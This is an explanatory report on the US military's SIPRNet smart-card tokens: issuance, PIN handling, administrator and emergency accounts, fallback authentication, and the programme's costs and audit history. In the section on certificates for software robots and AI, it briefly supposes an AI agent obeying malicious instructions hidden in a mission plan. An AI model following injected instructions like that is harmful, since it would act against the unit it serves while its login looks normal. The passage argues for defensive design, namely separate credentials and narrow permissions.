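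The PIN offers less protection once the user has entered it. The Air Force PKI System Program Office told users in 2011 that computers did not store the PIN temporarily. The 2021 manual requires both NIPRNet and SIPRNet computers to store it for ten minutes, presumably so that people don't have to retype it for every website and signed email. During those ten minutes, anyone at a workstation with the token still in it could probably act as the user. It is therefore important to remove the token before leaving, and the Department of the Air Force also requires users to log off when they finish.

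### What happens if she uses the wrong computer

SIPRNet tokens are not allowed in unclassified workstations, a rule the Air Force PKI System Program Office took from a February 2011 committee memorandum. If Diaz puts her SIPRNet token into her NIPRNet computer by mistake, she must not enter the PIN. If she has already entered it, the incident is a potential security violation. She must then return the token to an LRA, who has the certificates revoked, and report the incident to the local information security officer for investigation.

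The rule depends on whether Diaz entered the PIN, because malware could then record it or have the unlocked chip sign something. If Diaz removed the token while it was still locked, very little was exposed. The committee issued newer guidance on handling tokens in 2016, and the Air Force's manual refers users to it, so the exact procedure may have changed.

Inserting a CAC into a SIPRNet computer can also be a problem. Properly configured software, which the Air Force calls "domain aware middleware", recognises that the card belongs to another network and refuses the PIN. The user has usually committed no violation if this software is working, but if it isn't, just inserting the card is a potential violation. Investigators then have to rule out that the computer wrote classified data to the card and that the card carried malicious code onto the network.

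In 2011 the two cards also needed different readers and software. The chips ran at different voltages, and the Air Force did not allow people to move a reader from a NIPRNet computer to a SIPRNet one. Tired people will sometimes choose the wrong card, so it helps if that card doesn't work.

### Forgotten PINs and expiring certificates

Diaz can change her PIN at her own workstation if she knows the current one, but she doesn't have to change it on a schedule. If she forgets it or locks the token, she has to go to an RA, an LRA or a trusted agent.

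A PIN that someone else has learned is a more serious problem than a forgotten one. The Department of the Air Force treats this exposure as a probable compromise of the token's certificates, because the other person may already have used them. Changing the PIN would lock that person out but would not show what they had already done.

The certificates last three years. Diaz can ask for new ones during the last 60 days, and if she needs them sooner, the old ones must be revoked first. The committee also limits the keys to three years, so at the end of a full term she gets new keys rather than a later expiry date on the old ones.

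Diaz can request new certificates electronically and sign the request with her current one. A thief who had her token and PIN could do the same before the old certificates expired. The committee therefore requires that if officials discover a key was already compromised when someone used it to request new certificates, they revoke those too, along with any that followed from them. It also bars an identity certificate from running more than six years past the last face-to-face check, so Diaz can renew remotely once for a full three years and must appear in person the next time.

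### Reporting and replacing a lost token

If Diaz can't find her token, she must tell the LRA at once, and he asks the RA to revoke her certificates. The RA has to verify that the request is genuine, because someone could otherwise use false requests to lock a whole headquarters out of its network.

The committee accepts a revocation request signed with the key that may have been stolen. Only the owner or the thief could have signed it, and if the thief did, the certificate should be revoked anyway. But nobody may use the key of a suspended certificate to ask for the certificate to be restored.

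A CA that supports suspension can temporarily block Diaz's certificates if, for example, she left the token in a locked office and is fairly sure it is still there. The RA must then review the case at least monthly. A superior can also ask for a suspension if someone known to have a token doesn't turn up for work.

For a suspected theft, the Department of the Air Force requires revocation within 24 hours of the report or by the next duty day, whichever comes first. The revocation then takes time to reach every agency's servers, so a thief who also knew the PIN could use the token for about a day and a half in the worst case, unless an administrator disabled the account sooner. The committee's six-hour limit for publishing a revocation is stricter, but it starts only when an official first opens a valid request, and an email that arrives on Friday night may go unread for a while.

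To get a replacement, Diaz needs a signed and dated memorandum from her commander, on the unit's letterhead, authorising the LRA to issue one. This makes it harder for her to claim a loss and collect a second token for someone else. Her commander, who can discipline her, also learns of the loss, which probably encourages people to look after their tokens. The memorandum can be signed in ink, so a determined forger could produce one, but he would still have to get past the LRA. After a revocation for compromise, the committee requires the holder to repeat the whole identity check in person.

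If the missing token turns up after officials have confirmed that Diaz lost control of it, they must destroy it. Somebody could have tampered with the chip, and replacing the token costs less than checking the chip.

### Leaving the base

Two years later the Air Force transfers Diaz to another base. Before she can leave, she must complete a departure checklist that includes SIPRNet. Her unit's support staff must close her account, and she must return the token to the LRA, before that item is signed off. Contractors do the same when their contract ends. Someone who only changes offices on the same base can keep the token.

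The Air Force makes her return the token when she moves, even though its certificates would work just as well at the next base, which means someone has to decide again whether she needs SIPRNet at all. Her access form for the unclassified network can follow her to the new unit, but for SIPRNet she has to submit a new form, with a new sponsor who must justify the access. People who move often tend to accumulate permissions from old jobs, and this is a simple way to prevent it.

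The LRA wipes the returned token and puts it back in stock for the next user, which he can do because nothing on its face identifies Diaz. In 2011 the procedure was to revoke the certificates as well. The committee's 2014 policy makes revocation optional for a returned token only if nobody suspects a compromise, the chip doesn't let users export keys, officials guarded the token until they erased or destroyed it, and they recorded doing so. A certificate that is still valid does no harm if the only copy of its key no longer exists. But skipping revocation is safe only if the records are right, and revoking every returned token's certificates would be simpler to verify.

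Generals and members of the Senior Executive Service, the top rank of federal civilians, may keep their tokens when they change bases. They notify the LRA at the old base, who updates the token's location in the management system and sends a digitally signed email to the LRA at the new base. This avoids a gap in access for people who may need SIPRNet on the day they arrive. It also means that users whose accounts would be most valuable to an enemy get fewer physical checks than an ordinary airman.

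### How the token differs from the CAC

The Department of Defense's *X.509 Certificate Policy* (2025) sets different rules for Diaz's CAC, and a different office issued the card. Many of the differences exist because the CAC is also her military identity card.

| | CAC | SIPRNet token |
|---|---|---|
| Where she gets it | A card office tied to the personnel system | An LRA, usually in the base communications unit, or a trusted agent |
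| What is printed on it | Her photograph and personal details | Nothing that identifies her |
| Use at gates and doors | Yes | No |
| When she must return it | When it expires or she no longer needs it | When she leaves the base or no longer needs it |
| Who can use the card after her | Nobody, because it is personalised | Another user, once an LRA has wiped it |

The personnel office issues CACs and LRAs issue SIPRNet tokens, so a corrupt official in either role can't issue the other's card. The SIPRNet token has a blank face, so a stranger who finds a lost one can't tell whose it is. The drawback is that a guard or colleague can't tell from the card that the wrong person is carrying it.

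The Department of the Air Force lists the CAC at level 3 and the SIPRNet token at level 2 under the federal standard for cryptographic hardware, where a higher level means better protection against physical tampering. The NSA separately approves the token for use on Secret networks, so the two ratings don't show which card would be harder to break. They do suggest that a good part of the token's security comes from the strict rules about custody, replacement and return.

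## How are administrators, machines and exceptions handled?

Most people on SIPRNet log in as Diaz does, with one token tied to one person. Some accounts don't fit that pattern. An administrator can change the network itself, different people staff a duty desk each shift, and a router has no user to enter a PIN. Some equipment can't read a token at all. Attackers have good reason to look at these cases first, because strict rules for ordinary users achieve little if an administrator can log in with just a password.

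### A second token for administrators

Suppose Diaz becomes a system administrator. She keeps her ordinary token for email and documents and receives a second one, the Admin-I token, for her administrator account. DoD counts people who manage systems, networks and databases as administrators, along with security analysts who manage audit logs. DoD probably includes the analysts because anyone who can edit the logs can hide what other people did.

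Unlike Diaz's ordinary token, her Admin-I token holds only the certificate for logging in, so she can't use it to sign or decrypt email. DoD doesn't give a reason, but one may be that email is a common route for malware. If Diaz opened a malicious attachment while logged in as an administrator, the malware would run with her power to create accounts and switch off defences. She needs her ordinary account for signed or encrypted email, and malware opened there would get only ordinary permissions. The Admin-I token also has no encryption key for the CA's operators to copy, so its one private key should exist only on the chip.

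Someone without a certificate can still open an unencrypted email or a website, so other rules have to prevent this. The Department of Defense's *Interim Digital Authentication Guidelines for Unclassified and Secret Classified DoD Networks* (2018) made the Admin-I token mandatory for administrator accounts on SIPRNet. Administrators also had to follow a 2014 Cyber Command order on preventing theft of Windows credentials. The Department made an exception for device administrators who needed a web browser to fetch certificates, which suggests that the order otherwise keeps administrator accounts off the web.

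Credential theft is especially dangerous for administrators because they log in to many computers. Windows can leave credentials in a computer's memory, and malware there can use them to act as the administrator elsewhere. On the unclassified network, DoD therefore requires anyone who administers a whole domain, a group of computers under central control, to use a different token for that work than for individual systems. Malware that captures an administrator's login on one server then doesn't gain control of the domain. DoD's instruction doesn't state this rule for Admin-I tokens, although the Cyber Command order may impose it on SIPRNet.

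Diaz's Admin-I token comes from the same Secret-level PKI as her ordinary token. It protects her administrator account if someone takes over her everyday login, but not if an attacker controls the CA.

### Tokens that belong to a post

Watch officers, the people on duty at places such as operations centres, use an account that belongs to the post, so that each officer can pick up the previous one's work. DoD lets organisations issue a special SIPRNet token for such an account. Officers must sign in when they take over the position and sign out when they leave, and only one person may have and use the token at a time.

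The one-user rule matters because the server's log may show only that the duty desk opened a file. To identify the user, investigators have to compare the time in the log with the sign-out record. If two officers shared the token during a shift, investigators couldn't tell which of them opened the file. The comparison also fails if someone forgets to sign the sheet, so a role token gives weaker evidence than a personal one even when everybody means well.

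The U.S. Air Force (2021) requires a senior officer, normally at least a lieutenant colonel, to confirm that a unit needs a role certificate and to appoint a sponsor. The sponsor keeps a list of the people concerned and sends updates to the LRA. If the sponsor leaves the command without appointing a successor, officials treat the certificate as compromised and revoke it. This stops shared accounts from staying active, as they often do, after everyone who knows their purpose has left.

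A general's staff need to read and answer the general's email, so DoD lets the general turn a personal account into a group account. Each assistant gets a separate token that opens it. The token carries a copy of the general's encryption key, so the assistant can read encrypted messages, but the signing certificate is the assistant's own. Assistants may sign on the general's behalf but never as the general, and DoD forbids issuing them a credential that asserts the general's identity. This is a sensible way to divide the job, although each extra copy of the encryption key increases the risk that one will be lost.

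### Which machines need certificates

DoD requires a machine certificate on every device that uses internet protocols on its Secret networks, including web servers, routers, domain controllers and mobile phones. If people from other military organisations or from outside DoD regularly use a device, its certificate must come from the NSS PKI. Otherwise, an "only locally trusted" CA may issue it.

The Department of Defense's *Identity Authentication for Information Systems* (2023) normally requires a device to prove its identity to the network before a user can log in from it. If a thief plugs his own laptop into a SIPRNet socket, the network should therefore reject it before he can present a stolen token. The main exceptions are closed networks in guarded rooms and field systems with poor connections.

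Most machine certificates have private keys stored in software, where an intruder can copy them more easily than from a token. DoD also allows computers to store the key in a trusted platform module, a security chip built into the machine.

A machine can't present identity documents, so a human sponsor usually vouches for it. In the U.S. Air Force, a system administrator establishes the machine's identity through a documented local process. An administrator who registered an intruder's computer would give it a valid identity on the network, which is another reason to guard administrator accounts closely. Registering every workstation by hand would also take a lot of work. DOT&E described plans for a central system to issue certificates to workstations, routers and web servers.

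### Certificates for software robots and AI

DoD also allows machine certificates on both its Secret and unclassified networks for software robots and AI systems that act for people or organisations. Each program must have its own authorisation for whatever it does.

Suppose Diaz's unit uses an AI agent to check mission plans for errors. The agent has its own certificate instead of using her token, and it doesn't inherit her permissions, so someone has to decide separately which files it needs. If it starts behaving oddly, officials can revoke its certificate without locking her out. The logs also show whether she or the agent opened a file. AI developers likewise have to choose whether the agents working inside their own companies get separate credentials.

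The certificate identifies the program that is connecting but doesn't guarantee what it will do. If someone hid malicious instructions in a mission plan and the agent followed them, its login would look normal, and only narrow permissions would limit the damage.

In 2023 the Department of Defense held unattended bots, scripts and monitoring tools that log in as users to the same standards as people. For the most sensitive resources, including anything an administrator can reach, this generally meant a certificate with its key stored in hardware. The Department's *Multi-Factor Authentication (MFA) for Unclassified & Secret DoD Networks* (2025) replaced the section containing those standards, but it does not apply to machines. Unless the Department has addressed this elsewhere, it isn't clear which standard an AI agent with administrator rights now has to meet.

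### When a user may log in without a certificate

The October 2025 memorandum governs how people log in to unclassified and Secret networks, and certificates are the first choice. The official responsible for the system's security may approve another form of multi-factor authentication if a device can't handle certificates, if some users couldn't get them without great cost or hardship, or in certain listed situations. Multi-factor authentication requires two different kinds of proof, such as a PIN and a physical key. A password alone is acceptable only where the list specifically permits it.

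| Login method | Unclassified networks | Secret networks |
|---|---|---|
| Approved PKI card or token | First choice | First choice |
| RSA SecurID hardware token, YubiKey or SafeNet code token | Approved fallback | Only after the user has logged on to the network with an approved PKI credential |
| Okta Verify with FastPass, or a passkey in Microsoft Authenticator | Approved fallback | Not approved |
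| Password alone | Only in listed cases | Only in listed cases |

RSA and SafeNet tokens produce one-time codes. A YubiKey is a small hardware key that signs a challenge, much as a smart card does. A passkey in Microsoft Authenticator works similarly but is stored on a phone. The Department doesn't explain why it rejects the Okta and Microsoft products for Secret networks. These products would be a poor fit because they normally rely on phones or internet services, and the Department separately bans personal devices from those networks.

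For example, Diaz might manage a SIPRNet router that she can reach only through a text command line, with no way to pass her smart card through to it. She first logs on to the network with an approved PKI credential, then uses a YubiKey to open her administrator account on the router. Someone who stole only the YubiKey couldn't log on to the network. But an intruder who already controlled a logged-on computer might need only the YubiKey to open that account, because the router never receives her PKI certificate.

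The 2018 guidelines already approved RSA tokens and YubiKeys for Secret systems that couldn't use certificates, but they did not state that the user had to log on with a certificate first. The 2025 memorandum states this requirement explicitly. It also approves SafeNet tokens, which the Department previously limited to the unclassified network.

The underlying rule is that a weaker method may extend a strong login to more systems on the same network but may not replace it. The Department of Defense applies the same principle when it issues the weaker credentials. Diaz has to log in with her PKI credential to enrol the YubiKey, and the issuing office records the link between them. If she loses the PKI credential, the office suspends the YubiKey too. It can restore the YubiKey if she gets a replacement PKI credential within 45 days; otherwise, the YubiKey's approval expires. If the Department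 fires her and revokes her PKI credential, it must revoke the YubiKey immediately. She also can't use one YubiKey to enrol another, which prevents a chain of credentials that nobody can trace back to the original identity check.

Units with poor communications get more freedom, since their security official may let the weaker credential keep working for up to 45 days after the user loses the PKI credential. That is understandable for a ship or a forward base, where a replacement may take weeks to arrive, but the weaker credential does replace the token during that time.

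The rules are less strict about which network the original credential comes from. For administrator accounts on both unclassified and Secret networks, the Department requires the user to have a CAC, a federal identity card or an alternate token, all of which are unclassified credentials. It requires the YubiKey to derive from an approved PKI credential but does not specify the Secret one. On SIPRNet the initial certificate login still provides protection, but a closed network may have no such step. In its 2023 instruction, the Department gives the example of checking a CAC on a NIPRNet workstation before issuing a login for a closed network. An attacker who could pass as the user on NIPRNet might obtain that login too, leaving the locked room around the closed network as the main defence.

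### Administrators and old equipment

The Department lets administrators who use a fallback credential reach their administrator accounts only from workstations or virtual desktops approved for the purpose, and only under a different profile from the one they use for ordinary work. They should also log in over an out-of-band network, which is separate from the one that carries everyday traffic. An intruder on an office computer then has fewer ways to reach the login page, even if he has stolen the credential.

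Some old systems accept only passwords. The Department puts a gateway in front of these systems until their owners can replace them. Diaz proves her identity to the gateway, normally with a certificate, and it logs her in to the old system. Some gateways use a password that expires soon afterwards, so there is no permanent one for her to write down or for malware to collect.

A gateway can become a shared weak point, like a company's single sign-on. To address this, the 2023 instruction requires general-purpose identity providers to have two people take part in any change to the configuration of the key that signs login statements, and to have an outside auditor check the service every year. A provider also can't vouch for a login at a higher level than the protection of its own key. If it keeps that key in software, it can't report a top-level login even when the user presented a hardware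 token.

### Emergency access

Token logins depend on machines that can fail. If an administrator accidentally deleted the Secret root from a network's lists of trusted authorities, valid tokens would stop working there, even for the people who could fix the mistake. The Department therefore permits two kinds of password-only administrator account on Secret networks.

A local account lets an administrator log in at the device itself. Administrators may use it only when the network or the normal login is unavailable. The owner must block remote access and keep the device in a room that only authorised people can enter. If portable equipment such as a laptop goes missing, it must be possible to lock or wipe it remotely.

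An emergency account is for a wider crisis. The Department still prefers a software certificate or an approved multi-factor method, but allows a password under strict conditions. Staff must keep the password in a safe or another locked container and replace it after a single use. Two people must be present to remove and use it. The account must alert administrators whenever someone uses it and switch itself off after a set time in case everyone forgets about it. The 2023 instruction already required the time limit, but its rules for crisis accounts did not mention the safe, the second person or the alert.

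This password bypasses the token, the issuing authority and the revocation list. If a company stored it in the corporate password manager, anyone who took over the corporate login could open the one account on the separate system that needs no second credential. Keeping the password in a safe avoids this because no network login opens the safe.

An attacker could also create the emergency by disabling the service that checks certificates. Administrators might then have to open an emergency account on a computer already infected with his malware. The single-use rule would make the recorded password worthless later, but the malware could still act while the account was open. The alert might not help much either. The Department wants staff to test it periodically during normal operations, but those tests won't show whether it gets through when the network is down.

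Changes made with an emergency account can remain after the account switches off. For example, an administrator, or malware acting as one, could use it to create an ordinary-looking account or add a new root to a server's trusted list. The Department also lets officials suspend many of its rules on issuing and tracking credentials for emergency accounts if necessary. Its conditions don't include a review of everything the account changed, although the technical guides that administrators must follow may require one. Without that review, the changes could let someone bypass the tokens indefinitely.

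## What has a second credential system cost in people, tokens and time?

The Pentagon gave the military services about 14 months to issue SIPRNet tokens to roughly 500,000 people. The services had reached the first large group of users by 2013, but officials then spent more than a decade fixing how they supplied, tracked and replaced the tokens. The tokens themselves seem to have cost about $10 each. Most of the expense and delay came from issuing and managing them, work that planners had badly underestimated.

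The best public evidence is in the annual reports of DOT&E, which relies on the Joint Interoperability Test Command to run the tests with ordinary users. DOT&E mainly judges whether a system is operationally effective, meaning people can do their jobs with it, and operationally suitable, meaning the military can keep it working. SIPRNet's tokens mostly failed on suitability, which depends on supplies, training and reliability.

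### The rush to issue tokens

In June and July 2010, while most of SIPRNet still used passwords, the testers gave tokens to a trial group. Officials issued the tokens efficiently, and users could log in to websites and sign and encrypt email with them. However, DOT&E reported that nearly ten percent of the tokens were defective. Some failed before anyone received them, but many failed after users had begun relying on them.

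The NSA, which ran the programme, limited its next order to 25,001 tokens and arranged a laboratory test that simulated three years of wear. The laboratory exposed the tokens to heat, humidity, salt, fog and static electricity. They passed, except that a moderate static shock could damage them. In January 2011 the NSA released the first batch and ordered another 60,000.

The main test ran from March to September 2011, with units such as Air Force Global Strike Command taking part. The testers split it into two phases because identifying users, configuring networks and handing out tokens took longer than expected. In the first phase they built up to 16,500 users, and in the second they checked whether the system still worked as more people joined. The programme office issued 17,194 tokens over seven months and received reports of 58 failures, about 0.3 percent. DOT&E accepted this as meeting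 the requirement that 91 percent of tokens last at least three years.

That was generous, because a seven-month test can't show much about a token's third year. Many of the tokens were probably only a few months old when the test ended, and the testers didn't examine tokens in field conditions or ones that had passed from one user to another.

The same test showed that nobody had defined how the services would buy, distribute and track tokens. DOT&E warned that this would probably cause large backlogs. The Pentagon's chief information officer nevertheless ordered the services in October 2011 to equip every SIPRNet user by the end of 2012. In January 2012 he approved full deployment and asked for another test of the supply arrangements.

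The predicted backlog appeared. By mid-October 2012, the services and agencies had received more than 530,000 tokens, but only 78,300 were in use, according to DOT&E. To reach 500,000 by the deadline, officials needed to issue about 38,000 tokens a week. In the year since the order, they had averaged at most about 1,500 a week.

By then there were plenty of cards, but not enough time to register and enrol people. Officials had been preparing tokens individually, so the programme office introduced bulk formatters, machines that prepare a stack of blank tokens at once. The services had 15 in late 2012 and more than 45 a year later. The machines sped up issuance, but an official still had to meet each user and check their identity.

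In its report for 2013, DOT&E said the services had met the order for the "initial target population". Some contractors, intelligence staff and users in the field still had no tokens. DOT&E didn't say how many, so it is hard to tell how close the services came to equipping everyone.

### Why the tokens were hard to track

SIPRNet tokens were harder to track than CACs because the military reuses them. To know how many usable tokens it has, a service must record each token's moves from the manufacturer to a warehouse, an issuing site and a user, and back. By 2012 there were more than 100 issuing sites.

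The original plan included no common system for tracking token inventory. The programme office added one, the Inventory Logistics System, and the testers tried it in January 2013. It couldn't properly track tokens that came back for reuse, record a shipment from one issuing site to another, or remove a single bad token from a stack. Staff had hoped it would replace their spreadsheets, but they still needed them and the system added extra steps.

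Other upgrades also made work harder. One feature blocked faulty tokens from re-entering the system, but it stopped field staff from wiping good tokens that users had returned. Another was supposed to let people recover old encryption keys, but they couldn't put the recovered keys on a token to read their email. Over the same period, the core system had two unplanned outages, of four and six hours, and 12 days of degraded service. In May 2013, DOT&E judged that neither the token management system nor the inventory system was effective or suitable. The services decided to keep using their own workarounds, partly because money was short.

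By October 2013 the programme was so late that the NSA had to declare a "critical change", a level of delay that requires a report to Congress. In March 2014 it also breached its cost limits. The Pentagon asked the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation, to find out what had gone wrong. In *Public Key Infrastructure (PKI) Increment 2 Root Cause Analysis (RCA)*, Gould, Aronin and Bronson (2015) concluded that nobody understood at the start how much work tracking and managing the tokens would take. They blamed government staff for this, and for reacting slowly once the problems became obvious. They also found no proper schedule that matched each planned feature with the people and money it needed.

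This explanation fits what the testers saw. The certificates worked, but the planners had treated the programme mainly as a way to produce them and had given much less thought to moving boxes of cards between warehouses, bases and users.

Reusing tokens may not have saved money. It saves a card worth about $10, but an official has to collect the old one, wipe it, update the records and store it. If that takes 15 minutes and the official's time costs $50 an hour, the labour costs $12.50, which is more than the card. An organisation with a few hundred users could destroy each returned token instead.

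### Failures, rationing and renewals

By 2013, users were reporting that as many as 15 percent of tokens failed in the field. The official figures didn't show this, because the programme had no accurate way of recording failures. If 15 percent of 500,000 tokens failed, replacing them would cost only about $750,000, but 75,000 people would lose access until they got new ones.

Pressure to replace tokens led officials to take risks with security. In 2014 the manufacturer corrected several faults in the token's operating system. DOT&E reported that the NSA planned to send 65,000 tokens with the corrected system to the Marine Corps and the Air Force before certifying that the system was secure. Six years later, DOT&E found that the NSA still wasn't fully following its own certification process before deploying new kinds of token.

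DOT&E warned in a December 2015 memo that unreliable tokens were still interfering with missions. The services then ran short of tokens and had to ration them in fiscal year 2016. DOT&E blamed poor supply planning, high failure rates and long waits for new types of token.

At the same time, the three-year certificates issued in the rush of 2012 and 2013 were expiring in large numbers, and renewing one through a registration authority was slow. The system that issues and revokes certificates also ran slowly from April to June 2016, which caused trouble for every service. An organisation that gives everyone a credential at once should expect a similar surge each time the credentials expire. It can avoid this by giving the first users certificates with different validity periods.

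The programme office meanwhile found a second supplier, Giesecke and Devrient, whose token used the same technology as the CAC. This token did better than the first supplier's in a test with 365 users. DOT&E compared the tokens by mean time to failure, the average hours of use before a token breaks.

| Token | Mean time to failure | Daily use it could support for three years |
|---|---|---|
| SafeNet version 4.0c, from the original supplier | 1,175 hours | About 13 minutes |
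| Giesecke and Devrient | 26,605 hours | About 5 hours |
| Pentagon's target | 43,000 hours | 8 hours |

Neither token met the target, but the target may have been too strict. Most people in the sample used their tokens for less than an hour a day, and only a few used them for much longer. The new token was good enough for most users, while the old one was inadequate for almost anyone who used SIPRNet regularly.

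The new token didn't work with many thin clients, which are simple workstations that run their software on a central server. The services discovered this after the programme office had bought 566,500 tokens. The office had known about the fault since December 2016 but hadn't investigated the cause or run proper trials on the kinds of computer that people actually used. A second supplier protects an organisation against the failure of the first one's product only if someone has tested the alternative.

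### The 143,000 unaccounted-for tokens

After a test from November 2020 to March 2021, DOT&E reported that more than 143,000 tokens, worth over $1.4 million, were unaccounted for. It again judged the token management system unsuitable. It also complained that the programme office had interfered with the testers' data collection, though not enough to prevent an assessment.

According to the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Accountability of Public Key Infrastructure Tokens* (2023), the estimated 143,000 SIPRNet tokens were in the manufacturer's vault, but officials couldn't say which parts of the military owned them. Testers had based the estimate on incomplete records and interviews. When the programme office checked, it found about 132,000. The tokens held no user certificates, so a thief couldn't have used them to log in to SIPRNet.

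Mistakes in ordering and delivering tokens wasted money more than they created danger. The services used to order tokens in bulk and have the manufacturer deliver them as needed. The Army, for example, ordered 90,000, took delivery of 40,000, and later bought more while the other 50,000 were still in storage. The programme office also sent the Air Force 45,000 tokens that the Air Force hadn't bought.

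The financial records were worse. The inspector general compared the orders in the programme's database with the invoices the Defense Manpower Data Center could produce.

| Year | Tokens ordered, according to the database | Tokens supported by invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 362,800 | 0 |
| 2018 | 152,700 | 84,250 |
| 2019 | 325,200 | 170,450 |
| 2020 | 127,900 | 125,800 |
| 2021 | 173,000 | 173,000 |
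| Total | 1,141,600 | 553,500 |

The centre's staff had no central place to file their paperwork, so much of it had disappeared. Without invoices, nobody could check whether the services had received what they paid for. The missing invoices don't prove that any tokens were missing.

The total is also surprisingly high. The orders cover four years, from October 2017 to September 2021. Giving each of 500,000 users a new token every three years would have required only about 670,000 over that period, and the services could reuse old ones. Broken tokens and a growing number of users might explain some of the difference. Some orders were probably unnecessary, and others may have been database errors.

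The DoD Inspector General found no such problems with tokens already in use. Auditors visited six headquarters offices and checked 107 users, and each had the token listed for them in the records. However, the auditors chose from people who were at work that day in offices around Washington, so they would have missed anyone who had left the job and kept a token. The sample is also weak evidence about small or remote bases.

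The programme office changed its procedures in March and April 2022. The manufacturer now ships tokens directly to whoever ordered them, and officials compare orders with invoices every quarter. In May 2022 officials making this comparison found that 100 tokens had gone to the wrong agency, and they quickly corrected the error. The manufacturer finished emptying the vault in February 2023.

DOT&E still rated token management unsuitable in its report for 2023, before the testers had finished checking the new procedures. A year later, it reported "significant improvement" in how the services and agencies tracked tokens and reconciled their records. In November 2024 it raised the rating to suitable with limitations, according to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). The limitations are in a classified document.

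The NSA declared the programme fully deployed in April 2025. It had originally expected to reach the decision on full deployment in March 2013, so the system for managing the tokens took about 12 years longer to finish than planned. People used the tokens on SIPRNet throughout those years.

### Cards or labour?

DOT&E's 2021 figures imply a price of just under $10 a token. This is a rough guide because DOT&E gave both numbers as minimums, but the price is plausible for a mass-produced smart card. Some accessories cost far more. CDW's *HP SIPRNet Solution* lists a retail price of $479.99, nearly that of 50 tokens, for a reader that lets certain HP office printers accept SIPRNet tokens.

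At $10 each, the 1,141,600 tokens in the database would have cost about $11 million, or less than $3 million a year. The system behind them costs much more. The Department of Defense's *2016 Major Automated Information System Annual Report* (2016) has these estimates, in 2015 dollars.

| Cost | Original estimate | 2016 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Developing and buying the system | $195.9 million | $242.2 million |
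| Operating and supporting it | $307.6 million | $257.3 million |
| Total over its life | $503.5 million | $499.5 million |

The Department of Defense also capped average running costs at $29.6 million a year for 2019 to 2028. Buying tokens at the rate in the database would cost about a tenth of that. The life-cycle total is roughly $1,000 per user for 500,000 users over about 20 years, or about $50 a year each.

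These figures overstate the cost of the second credential because the programme also paid for machine certificates on both networks and for alternate tokens on NIPRNet. They probably also miss some of its cost, since the programme had no money to buy equipment after fiscal year 2015 and the services presumably paid for later token orders from their own budgets. The Department doesn't give staff numbers or make clear how much of base officials' time it counts.

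A rough calculation suggests that this time could cost more than the cards. Suppose each enrolment takes half an hour of an official's time and an hour of the user's, including the journey, and that an hour costs the government $50. One enrolment then costs $75, more than seven times the price of the card. If 500,000 people each needed an appointment every three years, the total would be about $12.5 million a year. Letting people renew remotely every other time would halve that, but it would still be twice what the services seem to have spent on cards. The times and wages are guesses, but the cards would be the larger cost only if appointments were very quick or wages very low.

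Some of the labour doesn't depend on how many people enrol. The Air Force required at least two LRAs per base, so a small base needed two even if it issued only a few tokens a month. Nearly 200 sites had LRAs, which suggests around 400 trained people in one service, though many of them probably did other work as well.

DOT&E warned in 2012 that issuing certificates to all the military's devices would require substantial extra labour, and that registration staff were already too busy to support a planned test. Automatic enrolment was supposed to solve the labour problem, but in 2021 one method of automatically renewing device certificates still worked only some of the time.

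On the NSA director's recommendation, the Pentagon paused the second-card programme for six months to study whether one card, one certificate system or both could serve the classified and unclassified networks. The official responsible for major purchases concluded in April 2015 that sharing would cost more, take longer and not improve security, according to DOT&E. This is evidence that a shared card is not always cheaper, but by then the Pentagon had built most of the second system and issued hundreds of thousands of cards, so it was comparing the cost of finishing that system with the cost of replacing it. An organisation starting from nothing might reach a different answer about the card, though perhaps not about the separate authority behind it.

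### The Air Force cuts its issuing sites

The Air Force is now trying to reduce the labour. The Air Force PKI System Program Office's *Air Force Registration Authority Restructures the DAF LRA Program* describes a plan to cut LRA sites from nearly 200 to about 30. The remaining sites will mostly serve major commands, the Air National Guard and the Air Force Reserve. Other bases will rely entirely on trusted agents, and two teams of central RAs, one in San Antonio, Texas, and one at Gunter Annex in Alabama, will approve the requests.

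Suppose Diaz moves to a base that has made this change. A trusted agent there checks her identity. He can do about 90 percent of an LRA's work, but he can't start her SIPRNet certificate request, so an RA in Texas or Alabama does that.

Poor audit results are another reason for the change. The Department of Defense's Cyber Defense Command audits LRA sites, and its inspectors have repeatedly reported many critical findings at Air Force sites. The Air Force PKI System Program Office doesn't describe the individual faults, but says that such practices create serious risks from hackers and insiders. The command can close a site that breaks the rules and revoke the certificates that depended on it, in which case users would lose access because of someone else's mistake.

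Small issuing sites are expensive partly because SIPRNet registration needs an audit every year, compared with every three years for NIPRNet. The Air Force plans to use two auditors for 30 sites, and at that rate it would need about 13 for 200 sites. The command has also told the services to carry out more of these audits themselves, covering at least 60 percent of their sites in fiscal year 2026 and all of them within two years. That is slower than the yearly rule requires, unless the command's own inspectors cover the rest.

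Centralising should also improve security at the weakest point in enrolment, where a single LRA can issue a token alone. With a trusted agent at the base and an RA elsewhere, issuing a token takes two people. A dishonest agent can't approve a token for an accomplice, and a dishonest RA needs someone at the base to hand the token over. Full-time RAs will probably make fewer mistakes than people who issue tokens occasionally.

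However, everything then depends on the trusted agent's check of the applicant's face and documents. The Air Force trains these agents in one or two hours, with slides or an online course, and lets each base appoint as many as it likes. They are also exempt from the command's audits, so some of the fall in the number of audited sites comes from moving identity checks to them. The Air Force could reduce the risk by limiting the number of agents and having RAs call some applicants back by video to compare their faces with photographs from the personnel records.

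The new auditors come from the same registration authority (RA) office that runs the registration programme. The command will train and certify them, which is better than letting each local registration authority's commander fill in a checklist. But if the RAs make mistakes, their colleagues may be slow to report them.

The Alabama team is scheduled to work from 7 a.m. to 4 p.m. Central time, which is 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. in Japan during the winter. An airman in Japan who breaks a token in the morning might have to wait until the next day, unless one of the remaining LRA sites can help. A failure at the central office would also affect many bases at once.

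The Air Force planned to have the Alabama team fully working by 1 March 2026 and to move bases to the new system over several months, starting on 15 March. These plans don't show whether waiting times or audit findings have improved.

### Replacing the cryptography on both networks

A second certificate system also needs a second round of work whenever the cryptography changes. A powerful enough quantum computer could break the methods in common use by working out private keys from public ones. An attacker who got the root's private key this way could create a valid login for anyone. Post-quantum methods rely on mathematical problems that such a computer shouldn't be able to solve.

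The NSA has directed national security systems, which include SIPRNet, to move to post-quantum cryptography under its CNSA 2.0 requirements. The Pentagon has begun to plan for the change. DISA's *PEO Cyber 2025 Forecast to Industry* (2025) includes post-quantum cryptography in a planned contract to support the military's certificate systems.

For SIPRNet, the NSA will have to create a new root, and administrators will have to add it to every server's list of trusted authorities. The authorities under that root will need new keys, and so will every user, server and router. Some tokens may not be able to run the new methods, and the services will have to replace those. Administrators must also remove the old root at the end. Until they do, an attacker who can break the old method can still forge a login, even if every user has a new token.

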